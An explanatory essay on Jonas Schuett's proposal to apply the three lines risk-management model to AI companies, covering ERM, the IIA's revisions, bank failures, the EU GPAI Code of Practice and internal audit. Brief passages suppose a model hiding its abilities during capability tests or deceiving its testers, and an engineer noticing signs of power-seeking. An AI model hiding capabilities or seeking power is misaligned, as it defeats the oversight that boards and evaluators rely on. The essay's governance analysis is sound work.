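# Jonas Schuett's "Three lines of defense against risks from AI" and enterprise risk management

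## The three lines model and Schuett's question

The three lines model divides the work of risk management inside an organisation. Managers who run the business are responsible for the risks they create, specialist staff support and challenge those managers, and independent auditors check the work of both groups for the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association, publishes the model, and banks use it widely. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2025), Schuett asks how AI companies could adopt it and whether doing so would make their products less dangerous to society.

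Jonas Schuett, a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford when he wrote the article, starts from the problem that a company developing AI may not know whose job it is to manage the risks, even though it has economic, legal and ethical reasons to manage them. It could be the job of the researchers and engineers, the legal and compliance department, or a governance team if the company has one. Suppose the company is about to release a system that criminals could misuse. The engineers and the governance team each assume that the other has checked for misuse, and neither has broken a rule, because no rule assigned the task. The same problem can arise outside AI. The IIA's *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013) describes a worst case in which the various risk specialists do little more than argue about whose job a task is.

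### Enterprise risk management and ISO 31000

Much of the guidance companies have on managing risk belongs to enterprise risk management (ERM), which means managing all of an organisation's risks through one coordinated process tied to its objectives. Without such a process, the legal department may keep a list of possible lawsuits and the security team a list of possible break-ins, and nobody compares the two. The IIA's *The Three Lines Model*, an explanatory paper from December 2020, includes opportunities as well as threats in ERM. The IIA's *Statements of Position* (July 2026) describes ERM as a coordinated set of activities (identifying, assessing, managing, monitoring and reporting), not a single department.

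Schuett names two general guides that an AI company could adapt. One is ISO 31000, the risk management guidelines of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The other is *Enterprise Risk Management: Integrating with Strategy and Performance*, published in 2017 by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), an American body sponsored by accounting and auditing associations.

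ISO (2018), in guidelines that any organisation can adapt to its own context, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", so a risk is always a risk to something the organisation is trying to achieve. If a company's product harms strangers and the company faces no lawsuit or lost business as a result, the harm is not a risk in this sense unless the company has made avoiding it an objective. This matters more in practice for AI companies than for most manufacturers, because much of the possible harm from AI would fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

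According to ISO, the second edition of its *Risk management*, published in February 2018, remains current after a review in 2023. ISO also lists a draft third edition that will replace it. The comment period on that committee draft closed on 1 March 2026.

ISO 31000 and the COSO framework describe how to manage risk, while the three lines model sets out who does it. The IIA argued for the model on this basis in 2013, when it called risk management frameworks "largely silent" on how to assign and coordinate specific duties. The 2018 edition of ISO 31000 does give leaders a duty to make risk management part of everything the organisation does. The Federation of European Risk Management Associations lists this stronger focus on top management among the main changes in *New edition of ISO 31000 available*. But that duty doesn't determine which team, several levels down, has to test a system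 before release. The IIA also recommended the three lines model for organisations with no formal risk management framework.

### The model of 2020

Schuett works mainly with the version that the IIA published in July 2020, which has four actors. The governing body, usually the board of directors, answers to stakeholders for the organisation's success and decides how much risk the organisation is willing to take. Management works to achieve the organisation's objectives, which includes managing risk. Internal audit is part of the organisation but independent of management. It provides assurance, an independent and evidence-based statement that risk management is adequate and effective. External assurance providers, such as outside audit firms, provide additional assurance where the law requires it or where the board or management wants it.

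The numbered lines are roles, and management holds the first two. People in the first line provide products and services to clients and manage the risks involved. People in the second line contribute expertise, support, monitoring and challenge on risk. For example, a product manager who decides what safeguards a new service needs is doing first line work. A risk officer who designs the method for rating risks, and objects when the product manager rates one too low, is doing second line work. Internal audit is the third line. The IIA acknowledges that the governing body's role is logically a line too, but left it unnumbered to avoid confusion.

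The governing body delegates responsibility and resources to management and oversees internal audit. Management and internal audit both report to the governing body and are accountable to it. They coordinate their work to avoid gaps and needless overlap, but neither has authority over the other. The IIA gives the governing body strong powers over internal audit: it hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the audit plan, and can meet the head without managers present.

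The IIA holds that second line staff are never fully independent, because their advice and monitoring feed into management's own decisions. This is so even when a chief risk officer reports directly to the board, as the law requires in some regulated financial institutions. The second line can take on ERM, among other tasks, but the first line remains responsible for the risks themselves.

All the roles in the three lines model operate at the same time, rather than handling a problem in turn. The lines need not be separate departments, since one team, or even one person, can hold both first and second line roles.

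### Origins and revisions

Nobody has established where the model came from. Schuett mentions theories of a military, sporting or quality-control origin, and thinks the model took shape around the turn of the millennium. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, proposed something close to it in 1999. The first explicit mention was probably in 2003, in either a report by the UK Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, or a paper by Roman Kräussl. The FSA seems to have been describing an existing practice. According to *The Three Lines in 2026*, a history by the risk management software vendor Protecht, the FSA observed that many firms had already adopted a "three lines of defence" approach.

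The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which Schuett attributes partly to widespread failures of risk management. Banking supervisors paid more attention to chief risk officers and board risk committees, and began to recommend the model. Two European associations, one of risk managers and one of internal auditors, published a version in 2010. The IIA adapted their diagram for a position paper in January 2013. After that, according to Eulerich (2021) in *The new three lines model for structuring corporate governance*, hardly anything could stop the model from spreading.

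The 2013 version was stricter than its successor. The IIA placed the board and senior management outside the lines, as the parties the lines serve. It advised organisations to keep the three lines separate and clearly identified, and to combine them only in exceptional situations, mostly in small organisations. Eulerich reports that companies struggled with this because small ones could not afford to staff every function separately, and the functions in larger ones did not divide as cleanly as the diagram suggested. The IIA began a review in January 2019 and took comments from more than 2,000 practitioners. In the resulting version, the governing body is one of the main actors, management covers both the first and the second line, and organisations may blend or separate those two lines as they see fit.

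The IIA dropped the word "defense" at the same time. Its announcement explained that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves (IIA, 2020). Its explanatory paper of December 2020 gives a reason closer to the profession's own interests, which is that IIA members advise as well as prevent harm, and the old name made their work look too narrow. Schuett kept the old name. It suits his purpose well enough, because he wants to prevent harm and is not asking how an AI company should seize its opportunities. For that purpose, the new freedom to blend lines matters more than the name. If the people who build an AI system are also the only people who challenge its safety, the company can still claim to follow the 2020 text, whereas under the 2013 text it would have had to claim exceptional circumstances.

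In September 2024 the institute updated the IIA (2020) position paper to match the glossary of its new auditing standards. It kept the structure but added definitions, including one of "stakeholder" that includes the public. On 8 July 2026 it issued a new statement on the model, written mainly for boards. A companion statement covers internal audit's part in ERM. The two statements replace papers from 2024 and 2009, according to IIA Netherlands' *Statements of Position* (2026).

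The 2026 text has little effect on Schuett's argument. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds that the core structure is unchanged, with more discussion of coordination and independence, and Protecht sees no material difference from 2020. The risk management writer Norman Marks disagrees, arguing in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines* that the second line used to oversee the first and now offers it expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. But those four words were already in the 2020 paper, so the 2026 update cannot have introduced that role.

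Marks is more persuasive in doubting that the model still changes any decision a board would make. The 2013 paper listed typical second line functions, such as compliance and quality, but the 2026 statement lists none, and its definition could include an information security team, a finance department or many supervisors. Marks also recalls IIA leaders explaining in 2013 that they meant the model to show what internal audit does, not as a framework for organisations to adopt. If that is right, Schuett is using the model for a purpose its designers did not intend. However, this recollection is hard to reconcile with the 2013 paper, whose first recommended practice is to structure risk and control processes in accordance with the model.

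### How many organisations use it

Schuett cites a 2015 survey in which 75% of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries reported that their organisation followed the model as the IIA describes it. That figure excludes people who did not know the model. Their organisations are presumably the least likely to follow it, so 75% is probably too high for internal auditors as a whole. Schuett also cites a survey published in 2021, in which 88% of 415 chief audit executives (heads of internal audit) in Austria, Germany and Switzerland had implemented the model. The share was 96% among financial institutions.

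The IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise* gives a newer figure. Between September and November 2025, 3,235 internal audit and risk professionals answered a question about the model, and 72% worked in organisations that use it to define roles between the second and third lines. This question is narrower than the one from 2015, so the three-point drop does not show that use of the model has declined.

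Schuett infers from the two earlier surveys that most listed companies have implemented the model. That goes somewhat beyond the data, because the respondents were internal auditors, so the surveys missed companies without an internal audit unit. The surveys therefore have little bearing on young technology companies, which may have no such unit. Even where respondents said their company used the model, the lines may not be distinct in practice. In the 2025 survey, 32% of those who answered a separate question reported that their head of internal audit also oversaw, or had duties in, some second line function. The IIA permits this but wants a qualified third party to check that area.

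### What Schuett asks

Schuett asks how organisations that develop and deploy AI systems could implement the three lines model, and to what extent doing so would help to reduce risks from AI. Earlier writers had said very little about implementation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the playbook to its AI Risk Management Framework, suggests the model or a similar mechanism without specifying how to set it up, and the accounting firm PwC gave it a short section in a blog post. Schuett found no thorough discussion of whether AI companies should adopt the model. He treats this as an open question because the model has serious critics and there is little evidence that it works.

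Schuett's article is about assigning and coordinating responsibilities, and does not cover how a company should identify, assess or respond to particular risks. It also excludes hardware companies, nonprofits and academic institutions. Most importantly, Schuett focuses on harm to society much more than on harm to the company, such as litigation or reputational damage. He notes that the two sometimes coincide, since preventing an accident can also prevent a lawsuit.

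This last choice fits poorly with the tools he borrows. ERM and the three lines model both serve the organisation's own objectives, and a company could apply either one perfectly while ignoring a danger to everyone else. The IIA's texts leave some room for a wider view. Its paper of December 2020 mentions future generations among the stakeholders whom an organisation's actions may affect, and the board's task is to align activities with the "prioritized interests of stakeholders". But the board sets those priorities, so the model can protect society in the way Schuett hopes only if the board first decides that harm to society counts.

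Schuett posted *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* as a preprint in December 2022. *AI & Society* accepted it in October 2023, and it appeared in volume 40, issue 2, in 2025. In the preprint, Schuett (2022) set out to study the prevention of "individual, collective, or societal harm". He narrowed this to societal harm in the published introduction but kept the broader phrase in the conclusion.

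Schuett also changed his examples of big tech companies, from Google and Microsoft in the preprint to Microsoft and Meta in the article. His examples of medium-sized research labs, DeepMind and OpenAI, stayed the same. He admits that the boundary between the two categories is blurry, since DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, and OpenAI had a strategic partnership with Microsoft.

By late 2026, the boundary between the two types of company has blurred further. "Medium-sized research lab" no longer describes OpenAI or Anthropic (which Schuett adds in his conclusion). Both sell AI products on a very large scale, so they have product managers as well as research leads to hold responsible. Google DeepMind is still a lab inside a big tech company and fits both types or neither. The distinction behind the labels remains more useful than the labels themselves. Schuett's big tech companies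 already had risk and internal audit departments and would need to extend those departments' work to AI's effects on society, whereas his labs would mostly have to create such departments. Which task a company faces depends on the departments it already has, regardless of its size.

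## How managers own AI risks and risk staff challenge them

### The first line

In Schuett's proposal, the people who build an AI system also manage its risks, and responsibility follows the company's chain of command. At a big tech company, the first person responsible is the manager of the AI product. If AI is only one part of a product, it is whoever leads the development of that part. Schuett's example is WaveNet, a speech model inside Google Assistant. At a research lab, responsibility starts with the research leads, the senior researchers who run individual projects. Managers above them may cover wider areas, such as gaming or reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards). The executive in charge of product development or research, such as the chief technology officer or the chief scientific officer, is ultimately responsible.

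Schuett thinks it is often a bad idea for two or more executives to share that responsibility, because sharing dilutes it. His advice is hard to follow in a company where one executive runs research and another runs products, because the same AI model passes from one to the other. Whichever executive the company chooses will have to answer for some of the other's decisions, though that is probably still better than sharing the responsibility.

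### The risk management process

Schuett suggests tools for most steps of the ISO 31000 process. In the first step, which covers scope, context and criteria, an AI company decides which system to examine, whom it could harm, and how much risk is acceptable. Schuett suggests no particular tool for this step.

The next step is to identify risks. The first line can consult taxonomies (organised lists of possible harms) and databases of past AI incidents. Both cover only harms that someone has already imagined or experienced. Scenario analysis, in which staff work through how a situation might develop, is better suited to finding new harms.

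In risk analysis, staff then estimate how likely and how severe each risk is. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they break an accident into a chain of events and estimate the probability of each. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates anonymously, see the group's answers and revise their own. A simpler method is a risk matrix, a grid that plots likelihood against severity. All three methods need information from tests of the AI system's capabilities, especially dangerous ones, and of the company's safeguards. AI researchers call such tests "evaluations", but in ISO 31000 evaluation is a later step, in which the company compares the estimated risk with the criteria it set at the start.

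If the risk is too high, the company has to treat it. Schuett mentions several ways to change how a model behaves. Developers can train it further on a carefully chosen set of examples, or on people's judgments of which outputs are better. In a variant called constitutional AI, another AI system makes those judgments. A company can also strengthen its security against theft of the model, restrict the publication of harmful research, or let customers send requests to the model without being able to download it.

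Monitoring and reporting continue throughout. Schuett wants the first line to keep discussing expected and actual results with the governing body. Its reports could include a risk register (a list of risks and their ratings) and documents about particular models, their training data and the systems built around them.

Many AI companies now describe much of this process in a frontier safety framework, a published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their most capable models. Anthropic's "responsible scaling policy" was an early example. Schuett counts these policies among the first line's measures but expects the second line to help with them.

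### The second line

The second line gives researchers and product managers expertise that they lack. A lawyer might explain what the EU's AI Act requires, an engineer might design a test for dangerous capabilities, and an ethicist might help set a threshold for fairness. Second line staff also draft policies and templates and train colleagues, for example in how to process training data in line with EU data protection rules.

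Risk staff also check whether risk management is effective and adequate. Schuett calls it ineffective if the company misses its risk objectives, such as reducing a risk to an acceptable level, and inadequate if the company could have achieved the same results with fewer resources. His suggested indicators are the number of risks identified, the number of incidents, and the percentage of staff trained. These can be misleading, because a rise in identified risks may mean either that a product has become more dangerous or that staff have started to look harder, and a company that trains all its staff can still release an unsafe product.

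Schuett wants a chief risk officer (CRO) to be the single point of accountability for the risk management process, but the CRO does not own the risks. The executive in charge of research or products should answer for it if the company releases a model with safeguards it knows to be weak, while the CRO should answer for it if the company had no sound method for testing safeguards. The CRO reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee, so bad news can reach them without going through the first line.

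Schuett places the legal and compliance team in the first line if it is responsible for ensuring compliance, and in the second if it only supports the people who make the decisions, for instance by writing legal opinions. A lawyer who can stop a release until the company fixes a data protection problem would therefore be doing first line work, while one who only writes the product manager a memo about the problem would be doing second line work.

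If a company already has a risk management team, Schuett would make that team responsible for AI risks rather than set up a separate one, because two teams might each leave a problem to the other. A lab without a risk management team could create one or give the work to people elsewhere in the company. When Schuett wrote, OpenAI already had such a team, its new Preparedness team.

Schuett concludes that companies should "arguably avoid" giving second line duties to technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams. He notes that these teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, so a company would have to prepare them, perhaps with workshops. This is one of the weaker parts of his proposal, because he wants the second line to know how to test for dangerous capabilities, and safety researchers are the people most likely to know. A better reason for caution is that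 a safety team that builds the safeguards should not be the only one to judge whether they work. But a company could meet that concern by having some safety researchers build safeguards and others test them.

### Harm to the company and harm to others

Schuett observes that existing risk teams mostly watch for risks to the business, and that risks to society are usually not a major concern. This is a drawback of making such a team responsible for AI risks, because it could simply list the ways AI might hurt the company. To get the result Schuett wants, the company would have to change what the team measures to include harm to outsiders, even when that harm doesn't affect the company.

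Suppose the misuse of a model has a 5% chance each year of causing $200 million of harm to the public, an expected harm of $10 million a year. The board has set the company's risk tolerance, the level of risk it will accept, at $3 million a year. The first line reports that the safeguards stop 80% of cases, which leaves $2 million a year, and proposes to release the model. The second line runs its own tests and finds that the safeguards stop only 60%. That leaves $4 million a year, which is above the tolerance.

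The decision still belongs to the executive who owns the risk. That executive can try to show that the retest was wrong, restrict access to the model, delay the release, or improve the safeguards until they stop at least 70% of cases, which would reduce the expected harm to $3 million. The executive cannot accept $4 million, because it exceeds the board's limit and only the board can raise that limit. If the executive and the CRO cannot agree on which test to believe, the dispute should go to the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

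If the risk team counted only the company's own losses, the retest might not affect the decision to release. Suppose the company expected to bear a quarter of the harm, through settlements and lost business. The team would then put the remaining risk at $1 million, well within the tolerance, and the release would go ahead.

Even when the team counts the right harm, a single figure for expected harm doesn't show how likely or how severe a bad year would be. On the second line's figures, the expected harm is $4 million a year, but most years will bring none and a bad year will bring $200 million. The chance of a bad year is 2%, so the chance of at least one in ten years is about 18% if each year is independent. On the first line's figures, that ten-year chance is about 10%. A one in 500,000 chance of $2 trillion of harm also has an expected value of $4 million, but few boards would want to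 treat the two risks alike.

The inputs are uncertain too. If the second line's 60% estimate came from 50 test attempts, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 46% to 74%, so the safeguards might meet the 70% requirement. The 5% chance of misuse matters just as much and is harder to test. If the true figure were 10%, the risk would exceed the tolerance even with safeguards that stopped 80% of cases. Criminals also repeat whatever works, so an average over many kinds of attempt may overstate the protection.

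Giving a range would be more honest than giving a single number. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, explains that the EU's code for advanced AI models allows companies to give ranges or orders of magnitude. His example is a 1% to 10% chance that someone misuses a model to kill more than a thousand people. A board can't compare a range with a risk tolerance as easily, but it can see how much of the decision rests on guesswork.

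### Where the lines failed in banks

The second line in the example could run its own test. Risk staff in banks have sometimes had to rely on the people they were checking. In *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, Arndorfer and Minto (2015) trace past failures of the three lines model to four weaknesses.

Banks rewarded first line staff mainly for making money, and much less for controlling risk. During the US subprime crisis, UBS built up large positions in mortgage-backed securities, and general reports to top management watered down the information about them. Arndorfer and Minto suggest making bonuses a small part of pay and withholding them until the employee has met a control objective. AI companies may have a similar problem if a research lead's promotion depends on finishing a model on time.

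Second line staff lacked independence too. They formally reported to the board but dealt with senior management day to day, and over time they could come to share the risk-takers' views. They also lacked the skills to challenge complex models, partly because first line jobs paid better and attracted more senior people.

Arndorfer and Minto illustrate the lack of skills with Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at Société Générale who held unauthorised speculative positions for more than a year. The bank's back office and risk control departments noticed irregularities and made several inquiries, but Kerviel gave untruthful answers that nobody challenged forcefully enough. Evidence seems to have been as much a problem as skill, because the departments relied on Kerviel to explain the irregularities they had noticed. Schuett cites a related point from Maria Zhivitskaya's 2015 research, that the second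 line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

The remaining weakness is that internal audit may misjudge where the biggest risks are. At UBS, the auditors did find control weaknesses at the critical mortgage desk, but took months to finalise their report.

The UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, set up after the scandal over rigged interest rates, was harsher. Its final report of June 2013 concluded that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities had become blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge the front line effectively. In 2023, *3 Lines Model and Risk Register*, published by FMSB, a standards body for wholesale financial markets, still described tensions and "cultural disconnects" between the lines.

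Arndorfer and Minto chose cases that went wrong, so we cannot learn from their paper how often a second line stopped a bad trade. But UBS and Société Générale both had people whose job was to catch these problems. Besides an assigned role, the second line needed standing in the company and its own access to the evidence, which in an AI company would mean access to the model and enough computing power to test it.

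### The European code of practice

The EU has since adopted a similar division of roles for the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Under Measure 8.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), companies that sign the Code define and assign four responsibilities for systemic risk, each of which corresponds to a part of the three lines model.

| Responsibility in the Code | Who holds it | Closest part of the three lines model |
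|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body | Governing body |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and the managers below them | First line |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run research or products, such as a CRO | Second line |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with external help as appropriate | Third line |

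The arrangements in the middle column are a safe harbour. A company that follows all of them, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure, but it may try to fulfil it in another way. Small and mid-sized companies have simpler versions.

The most demanding condition is that the second-line executive, who supports and monitors risk management, must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may produce systemic risk. The Code is stricter here than the 2020 version of the three lines model, which lets organisations blend the first two lines. However, the condition applies only to the executive, so staff further down could still work in both lines. Campos considers the Code's rules on responsibility its biggest change from what AI companies were already doing.

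The Code also covers some of what went wrong in banks. Under Measure 8.2, the company's management bodies oversee whether the people with these responsibilities get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. With those resources, a second line could run its own tests on a model instead of asking the first line for results. The Code is weaker on pay. Measure 8.3 asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture, but lists incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking as only one possible sign of it.

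The three lines model leaves the board to decide whose harm counts, but the Code gives signatories less choice because they have to assess systemic risks. According to Campos, companies must manage four of these risks by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The Code is voluntary, and independent experts drafted it. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Measure 8.1. Meta, one of Schuett's two examples of big tech companies, was not on the list. Measure 8.1 affects fewer companies than the 21 that signed, because the safety chapter matters only to providers of the most advanced models.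 In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs assumed that there would be about 5 to 15 such providers.

The European Commission stresses that the Code creates no obligations of its own. Signing it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is binding. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models with fines. Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

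Schuett may have influenced Measure 8.1. He and the drafters both use the phrase "cascading responsibility structure" for the way ownership passes down from executives to managers. In his preprint, Schuett thanks Markus Anderljung, whom Campos names as one of the chairs who ran the drafting. Schuett and Anderljung have both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Schuett now leads the risk management team under the name Jonas Freund, according to GovAI's *Jonas Freund*. This doesn't prove that Schuett influenced the measure, since the drafters could have taken the structure directly from the Institute of Internal Auditors or from banking, and Campos compares the rules to practice in finance and aviation.

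The Code and Schuett also differ on who assesses the risk. In Schuett's scheme, the first line estimates a risk and the second line challenges the estimate. In the Code, the second line executive's duties include "conducting risk assessments", while the owners manage the assessment process. Under the Code, the CRO's staff in the hypothetical example might have produced the first figure, and it is unclear who in management would have challenged it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here", and includes a detailed checklist for companies. The document was published on 28 October 2026, almost three months after the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

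## How internal audit informs the board

### The third line

Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of the first two and reports any shortcomings to the board. Schuett describes this as supervising the supervisors, since the second line already monitors the first. He also wants internal auditors to check how the company has set up the three lines model. For example, if the same manager builds a safeguard and signs off on its test, internal audit should tell the board.

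The head of internal audit usually reports to the board's audit committee, which consists mainly of directors with no management job at the company. The board also hires and fires the head of internal audit, so a chief executive who dislikes a finding can't simply replace them. Risk staff have less protection because they belong to management.

AI researchers often use "internal audit" more loosely, for any audit a company carries out on itself. Schuett's follow-up to his article on the three lines, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), distinguishes the two meanings. Engineers who test their own employer's model for bias are doing an internal audit in the loose sense, but they are not the third line unless they work outside management and report to the board.

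### What internal auditors would do

Some of the methods Schuett suggests need little technical skill. Auditors can interview research leads, sit in on a development team's regular meetings, and check key policies, such as the frontier safety framework, for flaws. They can also engage a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, before or after release. If the red team finds a serious danger that nobody in the first two lines had listed, the auditors learn something about the company's risk process as well as the model.

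Auditors can carry out formal audits or commission them from outside. A compliance audit checks whether the company follows laws, standards or ethics principles, while a risk audit is a more open-ended search for new dangers. Either could examine a model and its training data (a model audit), the model's effects (an impact audit), or how the company makes decisions (a governance audit). For example, a compliance audit of governance might check whether the company followed its own release rules, and a risk audit of a model might look for harms those rules don't cover.

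In his later article, Schuett applies this to the tests that AI companies run for dangerous capabilities. A company may never test for a particular capability, and laboratory results may not hold in the real world. The people who run the tests often built the model and want to release it. Most tests also record only what a model does, so their results would be misleading if a model learned to hide its abilities during testing. Auditors could question how the company chooses its tests, compare them with other developers' tests, and try to measure whether the model deceives its testers.

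Schuett also suggests that auditors oversee discussions of test results and challenge biased interpretations. That is close to the second line's job. An auditor who has helped decide what a result means can't later give the board an independent opinion on that decision, so it would be safer for auditors to observe these meetings and save their views for the report.

Frontier safety frameworks are a better target for internal audit. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks that Schuett examined all included commitments to pause development or deployment if safeguards were too weak for a model's capabilities. Because a pause is so expensive, the people judging the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. Internal auditors, who have no model to ship, could check whether that judgment was honest.

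### Who would do it

Schuett advises big tech companies to have their internal audit teams cover AI's risks to society, which those teams often neglect. The companies could create a sub-team or give the work to a few existing members. He advises research labs to create an internal audit team or give at least one person the job. One person could review policies and interview staff, but would struggle to check the technical work of several hundred researchers.

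In the later article, Schuett writes that few people know both AI and auditing. A company can train auditors in AI or AI governance specialists in auditing, and he recommends a mix. People who move to internal audit from the company's own safety team might end up auditing safeguards they recently designed.

An ethics board could also take on third line duties, usually alongside an internal audit team, if it is independent of management but still part of the organisation. Schuett's examples are Microsoft's Aether Committee and Meta's Oversight Board. If such a board includes academics or people from civil society, some of them could form a working group for these duties, though the group would be a poor substitute for full-time auditors. Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about what users may post, which is very different work from reading test logs and sitting in on development meetings.

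### Why directors need an ally

Schuett argues for internal audit mainly because the board depends on the people it oversees for information. Non-executive directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company's risks from executives. Schuett describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which the principal (here the board) relies on an agent (the executives) who knows more and may have reasons to withhold information. For example, an executive who wants to release a model may tell the directors what they hope to hear.

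The CRO's reports on the size of each risk only partly solve the problem, because the board also needs to know how far to trust them. The head of internal audit advises the board on this. For example, if the CRO reports that the risk of misuse is within the limit, internal audit might add that the estimate comes from a test written for an older, weaker model.

This information is valuable because the board can act on it. Schuett mentions that a board can replace a chief executive who repeatedly puts profit before safety, block a partnership with the military, or set up an ethics board. Internal audit has none of these powers, and a board that ignores its auditors will get little benefit from their work.

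Schuett cites OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 as a cautionary example. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because directors felt that he had withheld information and lied to them. After protests inside and outside the company, Altman returned and some of the directors resigned. Schuett concedes that nobody can tell what internal audit would have changed. The directors had already concluded that they could not trust Altman, but they lacked the support to make the dismissal last. Written findings from an independent auditor might have helped them explain their decision, but a stronger example for internal audit would be a board that approved a dangerous release because nobody had told it about the danger.

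Internal audit could also help staff reach the board. Schuett imagines an engineer who sees early signs of power-seeking in a model, and a research lead who threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to internal audit, which would tell the board without spreading sensitive details outside the company. This works only if internal audit is independent, because the engineer is worse off if internal audit passes the complaint to management instead.

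### Objections to relying on internal audit

Schuett wants companies to use outside auditors in addition to internal audit, rather than relying on outside auditors alone to inform the board. He argues that they may lack context, that companies may not want to show them sensitive research, and that their audits usually capture a single moment. This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because some AI companies have since given outsiders much deeper access.

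Critics in other industries complain that internal auditors step in too late, or side with the managers they should be checking. Schuett answers that both faults depend on how a company sets up internal audit and whom it hires, and are not inherent in internal audit itself. That is true, but if many companies with experienced auditors make these mistakes, an AI company setting up internal audit for the first time will probably make them too.

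In the later article, Schuett concedes that senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors and that every audit team constantly struggles to stay independent, which is one reason he also wants outside assurance. He thinks internal audit would have found flaws that could have added weeks or months to the six months OpenAI spent on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4. He argues that such delays can also benefit the company, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. An audit of risk management might not have caught those mistakes, so the example supports careful releases in general more than it supports internal audit.

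### Scope, staffing, timing and access

Schuett doesn't specify how an AI company should set up internal audit or what its auditors would do day to day. The company first has to choose what to audit. In a model audit, auditors check whether the tests and safeguards work. In an audit of the surrounding system, they check whether monitoring, access controls and incident response would catch a problem that the safeguards missed. In a governance audit, they check whether the right people made the decision with the right information. Governance audits cost the least and their findings stay valid longest, but they can miss technical failures. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures in 2017, yet it left a known software flaw unpatched and attackers used it.

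Staffing internal audit involves a trade-off between trust and secrecy. Employees know the company and can work inside its security systems, but outsiders may suspect them of protecting their employer. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but the company has to share secrets with it, and the firm may want to sell the company other services. A mixed team keeps the head of internal audit and the most sensitive work in-house and brings in specialists for particular tests. A company can also move from one arrangement to another, as the British online bank Monzo did. It began with a fully outsourced audit team in 2018, moved to a mixed one, and had a largely in-house team by 2024.

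Auditors in most industries review high-risk areas about once a year, which may be too slow for AI. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that criminals using its model for cyberattacks were still directing the operations themselves. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation. An audit plan written that summer would have been based on an outdated view of the threat by the end of the year. The IIA's standards require a new risk assessment for the plan at least once a year, and its guidance recommends a quarterly review. Updating the plan takes little time, but repeating the audits takes engineers and safety researchers away from their own work. Companies can save some of that time by automating checks of system logs. They can also add an unscheduled review, which takes about six to eight weeks, when something unexpected happens.

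Deciding what auditors can access is the hardest choice, because the evidence they need most is often the most dangerous if leaked. Organisation charts and written procedures show only how a company intends to work, so auditors also need interviews, incident records and sometimes the model itself to learn what it actually does. A company can let them examine sensitive material in a "clean room", a closed computing environment that prevents copying, or limit how long and how often they can use the material. OpenAI gave the evaluator Apollo Research limited access of this kind to the hidden reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini. If a company refuses access needed for an audit, the auditors should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance.

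### An audit of one release

Suppose the executive in the earlier example decides to improve the model's safeguards, which must stop at least 70% of cases to keep the expected harm within the board's limit of $3 million a year. Engineers rework them, and the second line repeats its 50 test attempts. The safeguards stop 36, or 72%, and the company releases the model.

The audit committee has approved an audit of release decisions in the year's plan. If the head of internal audit limits it to governance, two auditors can read the minutes, interview the executive and the CRO, and finish in three weeks. They will find nothing wrong, because the right people signed off on a figure above 70%. Checking the figure takes longer and needs skills the auditors lack, so the head of internal audit hires a specialist, who queries the model from a clean room without receiving a copy of it.

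In interviews, the auditors learn that the engineers saw all 50 test attempts while reworking the safeguards. The specialist writes 200 new ones, and the safeguards stop only 126, or 63%. At that rate, the expected harm is $3.7 million a year. The 95% confidence interval for the new result runs from about 56% to just under 70%, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the shortfall.

The audit takes eight weeks, and customers have been using the model throughout. Finishing it before the release would have caught the problem sooner but delayed the product by up to two months. It might also have made the auditors responsible for approving releases, which is management's job.

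The head of internal audit reports to the audit committee that the model exceeds the board's limit because no rule stopped the company from reusing old test attempts. She recommends new attempts for every retest and names the executive who must introduce that rule by a set deadline. The board can no longer assume that the model meets its limit. The auditors cannot withdraw the model, but the board can tell the chief executive to restrict access until the safeguards improve, or it can raise the limit.

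### Assurance from outside

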